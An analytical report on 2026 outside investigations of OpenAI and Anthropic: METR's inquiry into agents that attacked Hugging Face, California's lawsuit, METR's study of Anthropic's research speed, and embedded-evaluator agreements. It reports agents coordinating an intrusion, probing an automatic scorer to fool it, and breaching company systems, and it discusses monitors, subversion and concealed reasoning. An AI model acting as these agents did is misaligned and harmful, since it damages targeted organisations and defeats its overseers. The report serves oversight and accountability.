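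At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was too limited, OpenAI gave them a larger, overlapping one. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

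To test whether OpenAI had left out any important agents, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check was only partial, because OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board, but it was much better than trusting the company's selection.

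About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI said that its models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for judging risk because agents that learn to deceive a scorer may be able to hide other things from the people who rely on it.

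The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement left out several matters that a reader might care about more:

- the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
- whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face
- how training had produced the behaviour
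- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI reported that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims.

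METR had asked for more than this in principle. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that such an investigation could take months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

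Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

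OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that worrying about discouraging future invitations influenced its drafting and editing.

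A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates a plane crash. The criticism is fair about the scope, since OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, but weaker about the findings, because METR published an account of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's.

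### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating its breaches. The Straits Times reported on September 9 that METR would have eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. These terms could let METR investigate whether the breaches were part of a wider pattern, a question its agreement with OpenAI had excluded.

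If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a different project. On November 8, The Indian Express still described the inquiry into the hacking incidents as separate.

### What outsiders could find on their own

In the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their models had compromised other organisations, but says that nobody outside the companies could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

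He overstates the difficulty of discovery. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI had connected the attack with OpenAI's agents. The Insider reported that Transluce, a research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI. Targeted organisations can sometimes detect an attack even if they cannot tell whose model is behind it. They may also need AI to analyse the evidence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack records with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead.

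Holz's claim fits Anthropic's breaches better. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches and might never have known about them without its search. Outsiders are also unlikely to see near misses such as the June alerts at OpenAI, which left their traces on the company's own network.

Outsiders could not reproduce the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI withheld the model, which it had a good safety reason to do. Three outsiders verified a good deal, but only about one part of the incident and only because OpenAI gave them access.

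### California's lawsuit

California is trying to get information without relying on OpenAI's consent. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September, issued a subpoena later that month, and sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

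California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns some incidents that the public knows little about. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Both details appear in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which takes the passage about the subpoenas from the news site CyberScoop. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also says that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent.

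OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical report, the outside investigation and the new disclosure framework as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". He says OpenAI has notified the affected organisations and will continue to share information with the attorney general.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. It could include many minor episodes, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach. In late July, OpenAI said it had found only a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials, and nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. That statement and the figure of 80 could both be true, but outsiders would need a list of the incidents to check. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the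 state can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over its records, which METR had no power to do.

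## An outside study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents overlapped with another study it was doing at Anthropic. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and by how much. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that is easy to grade. METR was highly uncertain about the estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its team was not unanimous, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

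### What METR saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed about 15 employees. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what else it could see, which included:

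- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become, in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- the computing power that went into training, by area
- staff numbers, and how much progress the company credited to particular people
- how much code staff produced, and how much they spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys, analyses and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

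Two Anthropic researchers collected much of this data, analysed it and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two understand the subject better than anyone else at the company. Their help allowed METR to complete the study in eleven weeks, but METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own experts to find and explain the evidence. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics.

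Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR never asked to try those models. METR therefore checked and interpreted Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

### How METR estimated the rate

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years because models eventually get nearly everything right. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and so puts old and new models on the same scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could date an unreleased model by the day the model became available to most employees.

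The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum commenter who re-plotted METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the scores.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
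|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses other evidence | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed. Changing that assumption could move the estimate anywhere between 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

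METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The earlier rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. The company's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

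The benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that Anthropic sped up, but alone they would not justify much confidence in a doubling. METR also based its conclusion on interviews and on internal data that it could not publish.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, the simplest reading of that guess is that it would be doing so at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

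The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, though staff described "signs of life" in work that AI did alone. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

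In informal Slack polls, employees gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, which takes little thought, and METR's earlier research had found that developers overestimate how much time AI saves them. Even an accurate answer would leave the company's overall speed unclear. Suppose that half the time needed to produce a better model goes on work that AI can speed up, and the other half on things it cannot, such as waiting for a training run. (The split is invented.) If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the new model takes

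0.5 / 12 + 0.5 ≈ 0.54

of the time it used to, so the company works about 1.8 times as fast. A six-fold gain in the first half would already have made it 1.7 times as fast, so a doubling in what employees report need not mean much for the company. If AI can speed up only a quarter of the work, the 12-fold gain makes the company just 1.3 times as fast.

A different objection, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, is that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had a year earlier. The scores of OpenAI's models started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024,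 but had one of about the same size a year later.

This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, at least for late 2025, a period for which METR also gives other causes a large role. It is less clear that reasoning training could explain most of the extra speed a year later. METR was able to examine how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved in reinforcement learning and in pretraining, which helps in judging between the two explanations. However, Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, so readers cannot use them to make that judgment.

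### What the unreleased models added

METR's data included three models that the public had never used. Anthropic finished training the first, called Model 2, in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release the model.

Anthropic had published figures of at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system card and 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 card. Both were well above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate was higher still because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

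The unreleased models matter more for deciding whether the acceleration was a single jump or a lasting change in speed. Mowshowitz thinks someone could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept improving at its old rate. A jump can come from a single change, such as training a much larger model, and may not happen again. Someone who mistakes it for a lasting change will expect too much progress in the following year.

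To see how the two could be confused, suppose 5 of the 29 points Anthropic gained in a year came from one jump. The underlying rate would be 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the earlier 15. With only a few models after the jump, an outsider could hardly tell this from a steady rise of 29 points a year. When METR added the newer models, scores kept climbing, which made a lasting change more plausible. dprkay accepts that METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but finds that they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

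Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes too far in saying that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. nostalgebraist says that the break in late 2025 already shows up in the ordinary Epoch index, without any of Anthropic's private data. Outsiders did lack evidence that the faster pace had continued.

They probably weren't missing models far better than the public ones, either. On METR's chart, two unreleased versions have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. By dprkay's calculation, that gap equals about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

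### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could state its main conclusions about risk freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe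 without revealing the redacted information.

Readers can therefore tell roughly what is missing, which helps guard against a misleading report. But they can check the conclusions only with the benchmark scores, which METR was able to publish as a chart. Within days, dprkay had redrawn the chart with only the public models, with only the largest models and with no trend lines. Reanalysis like this can expose a weak inference, even one made by someone honest and careful.

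Outsiders cannot do the same with METR's finding on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its most important conclusions because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. Readers cannot see what changed METR's mind, so they cannot judge whether it might change again.

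Readers who are given only a conclusion lose more when it is a judgement than when it is a fact that others could confirm. If an evaluator reads a company's grading code and reports that a grader could see the model's reasoning, other competent evaluators would probably report the same. METR's figure of 80 per cent is a judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put the pieces together. Another team might have arrived at 50 per cent from the same data. Infobae reports that METR concedes the study is not transparent about the evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

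That makes METR's independence especially important. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish is a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so he was defending redactions in an area he is responsible for. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he says that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them match his. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He says publishing them risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries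 about. He says that Anthropic is still weighing this trade-off.

The roadmap argument is strong for specific techniques. Even learning that an expected obstacle didn't matter could save a rival months of work. Mowshowitz, who is usually harsh on the companies, wanted fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them.

The argument is weaker for aggregate figures. An estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving overall would show rivals that more progress is possible, which the headline finding has already shown, but not how to achieve it. The estimate would also help outsiders judge whether AI or reasoning training is responsible for the improvement.

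McCandlish's argument does not rule out showing the full report to other people bound to secrecy. A second evaluator could say whether it interprets the evidence as METR did, which would address the main weakness of relying on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the report and repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That decision does not fit the roadmap argument well, because the split would reveal something about the company's priorities, but it is hard to see how a competitor could use it to train a better model. Knowing the split would have helped the public judge whether safety work was keeping up with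 the faster pace.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a companion review on the same day, covering the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with AI doing research. The review shows that Anthropic's private account of how fast it was improving its models differed from its public one.

The risk report came out on August 14 and describes the situation on July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this claim the same day. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems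 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

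In Anthropic's defence, its public statement matched its best guess at the time. But the statement left out the company's doubt, and none of McCandlish's reasons applies to that omission. Rivals would learn nothing useful from reading that a company may have passed a factor of two, but regulators and investors would want to know, because readers who see "not yet" will assume there is still some margin.

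The difference also affects whether the company has crossed the thresholds in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' study and compared it with Anthropic's policy, went further in November, saying it looked to her as if the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders first heard this early warning almost four months after the date the risk report describes, which made it less useful.

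### What the companies have published since

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is improving its models in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy and what new precautions it is taking. That analysis could show whether the company accepts METR's view of the threshold. The writer Ramez Naam wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as of November 21, Anthropic had still released nothing as detailed as the data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI.

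OpenAI's figures measure how long a person would need to do the real research tasks that its models can complete inside the company. Naam looks at the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. He finds that the length of these tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart of task lengths would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy problems that a program can mark right or wrong, and that real work is much messier.

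His argument concerns the main limit of METR's study of Anthropic, which METR acknowledges. The acceleration is clearest on well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how much of it carries over to messier work. But OpenAI's data do not refute METR's finding. They come from another company, cover only about four months, and measure the length of task a model can finish, while METR asked how fast Anthropic's models are improving compared with their past rate. Both could be right if models are improving quickly on tests and more slowly at the work researchers give them.

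The two sources also have opposite weaknesses. Anyone can analyse the data OpenAI released, but OpenAI chose what to release. METR could ask Anthropic for the data it wanted, but readers cannot see most of what it received.

METR has also looked for evidence that does not depend on a company's permission. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents evidence on research-related abilities from METR's own tests of public models. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Such tests avoid redactions, but they cannot include models that only a company's staff can use.

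## Evaluators working inside the companies

Outsiders who want to study a model that only a company's staff can use must either work inside the company or rely on what it sends them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. The agreements that followed are good evidence of how much access and editorial freedom these companies will grant when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence of what will happen when an evaluator finds something damaging, because most of the work has barely begun.

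### The September promises

In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards moderating the pace of AI development. According to Reuters, he said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised "employee-like access", a phrase critics have since quoted back at him.

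OpenAI's next statement was more guarded. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September 22 document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Ahmad wants assessors to examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or using it internally. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception or getting round restrictions. In 2025, METR could ask about what training rewarded only in a questionnaire. Ahmad also wants assessors to test safeguards, with grey-box access. Under her proposal, companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

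On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no rules on how the reviews should work, so a company could arguably keep this promise by paying a consultancy to read its safety policy for a week.

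### The dispute over publication

The companies resisted the promise of editorial freedom once they began negotiating. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

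Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

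Neither reply contradicts the story outright. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can remove anything confidential has a lot of control over a report about its unreleased models, since almost everything in it is confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract between an unnamed AI company and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they are a bigger problem here because the confidential facts often show how dangerous a model is.

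The talks moved quickly. By October 8, Anthropic had become more open in its negotiations with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced the result on October 15. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
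- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. According to Infobae, six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

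Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR also says in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report will describe the scope and limitations of its work and the access it had.

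These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. In May, Anthropic could still veto METR's review of its risk report. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see the three sensitive kinds of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, lists them as things Anthropic can redact, but Reuters later called them off limits. The difference matters because METR can take a fact into account in its conclusions even if it can't publish it, but may not know what it is missing if it never sees it.

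Customer data and legal advice are reasonable exclusions. The case for excluding architecture is weaker, because a model's design can affect how much it can reason without writing anything down. If METR cannot see the relevant parts of the design, it will have to take Anthropic's word that a model does no complex reasoning outside the chain of thought, or rely on tests of what the model can do without written reasoning.

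It is also unclear how narrow the redaction categories will be in practice. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research speed is a poor guide, because Anthropic had a broader right to redact it. But Anthropic still describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the new categories include all of that information, METR's next report could have gaps in the same places as the earlier study.

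Anthropic's agreement also separates the six from their METR colleagues, including those who work with the company on other projects. This makes a leak to a rival less likely, but it also makes it harder for METR to use one of its advantages over any company's staff, its knowledge of how several companies work. The six cannot easily ask a colleague whether a practice that looks careless at Anthropic is normal elsewhere.

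### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its own AI agents. The researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to Reuters. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

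OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. The two evaluators announced these terms on October 22 and said they expected more transparency in future. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told Reuters that evaluators could disclose major redactions, so either its standard practice had changed since the summer or the pilot was an exception.

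### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

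Apollo has the longest confirmed period of access. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors, or the controls on it. The company's position consists of four claims, which Apollo will test:

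- Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will have access to OpenAI's released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Evaluators have rarely had this kind of outside-the-box access. However, it covers only the models, periods and questions that the two sides have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

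Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has selected. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

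There is a reasonable case for attestation, since employees can be wrong or repeat rumours about teams they have never worked with, and a report that relied on such remarks would be easy to discredit. But the rule most restricts the information that only a conversation can provide, such as whether managers ignored a warning. Asking OpenAI to confirm a remark may also reveal who made it, especially when the company has a short list of the people Apollo talks to. An employee who realises this may say less.

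METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and decide for itself what to look for. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but as of November METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement to do it.

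Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, judging whether the company's alignment tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, and to selected tests, many transcripts and some safety-case documents. They can ask for more, and will publish what they requested and what OpenAI declined to provide. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the terms.

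Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the vaguest agreement. It will use its tools to watch training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without telling outsiders much about how safe they are.

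### How close this comes to an employee's access

Critics complain mostly about evaluators' limited contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators who can read only the documents they ask for may never learn that a team was arguing about a problem.

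Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face inquiry, until the company dismissed him. He calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a grievance, but he also has direct experience of how the company deals with evaluators. Transluce supports him on the main fact, saying its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

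OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Ahmad says OpenAI is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The field has no settled standard, as OpenAI says, but the company had detailed proposals to work from. On October 14, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For an assessment of a company's AI agents, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes in a footnote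 that METR's assessment will be less expansive than this proposal. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Anthropic had agreed to something closer to METR's proposal a month earlier, which makes it harder to argue that such access is impractical.

Still, the access goes well beyond what outside evaluators usually get. Charnock and colleagues surveyed the public record earlier in 2026 and found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 working days. Apollo has about four times that, and Transluce's six weeks should also come to more than 20 working days, even with Christmas included.

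### The agreements side by side

The table compares the five arrangements with the most detailed public terms. It omits Goodfire because little is public about its terms. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI, first assessment | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | – | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints | Checkpoints from one training run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
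| Documents | Internal systems, with three exclusions | Code and documentation | Training data, test results, monitoring records | Transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Selected tests, transcripts, safety cases |
| Company staff | Employees, with the same exclusions | Some technical staff | Those OpenAI approves | – | Those OpenAI approves |
| Duration | – | Three weeks | Four months | – | Six weeks |
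| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Sensitive information, from a summary | Confidential information, but not merely for being unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Not independently | Yes, and explain their effect | – | Yes, if they affected its conclusions |
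| Who pays? | No fee to METR | No fee to METR | – | No fee to METR | No fee to Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing |

### What would happen to a bad finding

The differences are easier to see with an example. Imagine that a company trained an unreleased model with a faulty grader, which gave higher scores when the model concealed its attempts to get round restrictions. An employee also tells the evaluator that colleagues noticed the fault a month ago and left the grader running. (Both facts are invented.)

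At Anthropic, METR could publish the finding about the grader without the company being able to veto it. Anthropic might insist on removing details of how the grader worked if they fell into an agreed category, but METR could then say that it disagreed. The employee could probably have told METR about the delay without asking anyone. A first-tier evaluator such as SecureBio would be unlikely to find the fault, because its review covers biology and chemistry, and it would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything it did find.

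Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, the finding would have gone into the private report. OpenAI could have removed it from the public summary, and the evaluators could not have revealed on their own that anything was missing. In practice, OpenAI let them publish that they had found weaknesses in its monitoring.

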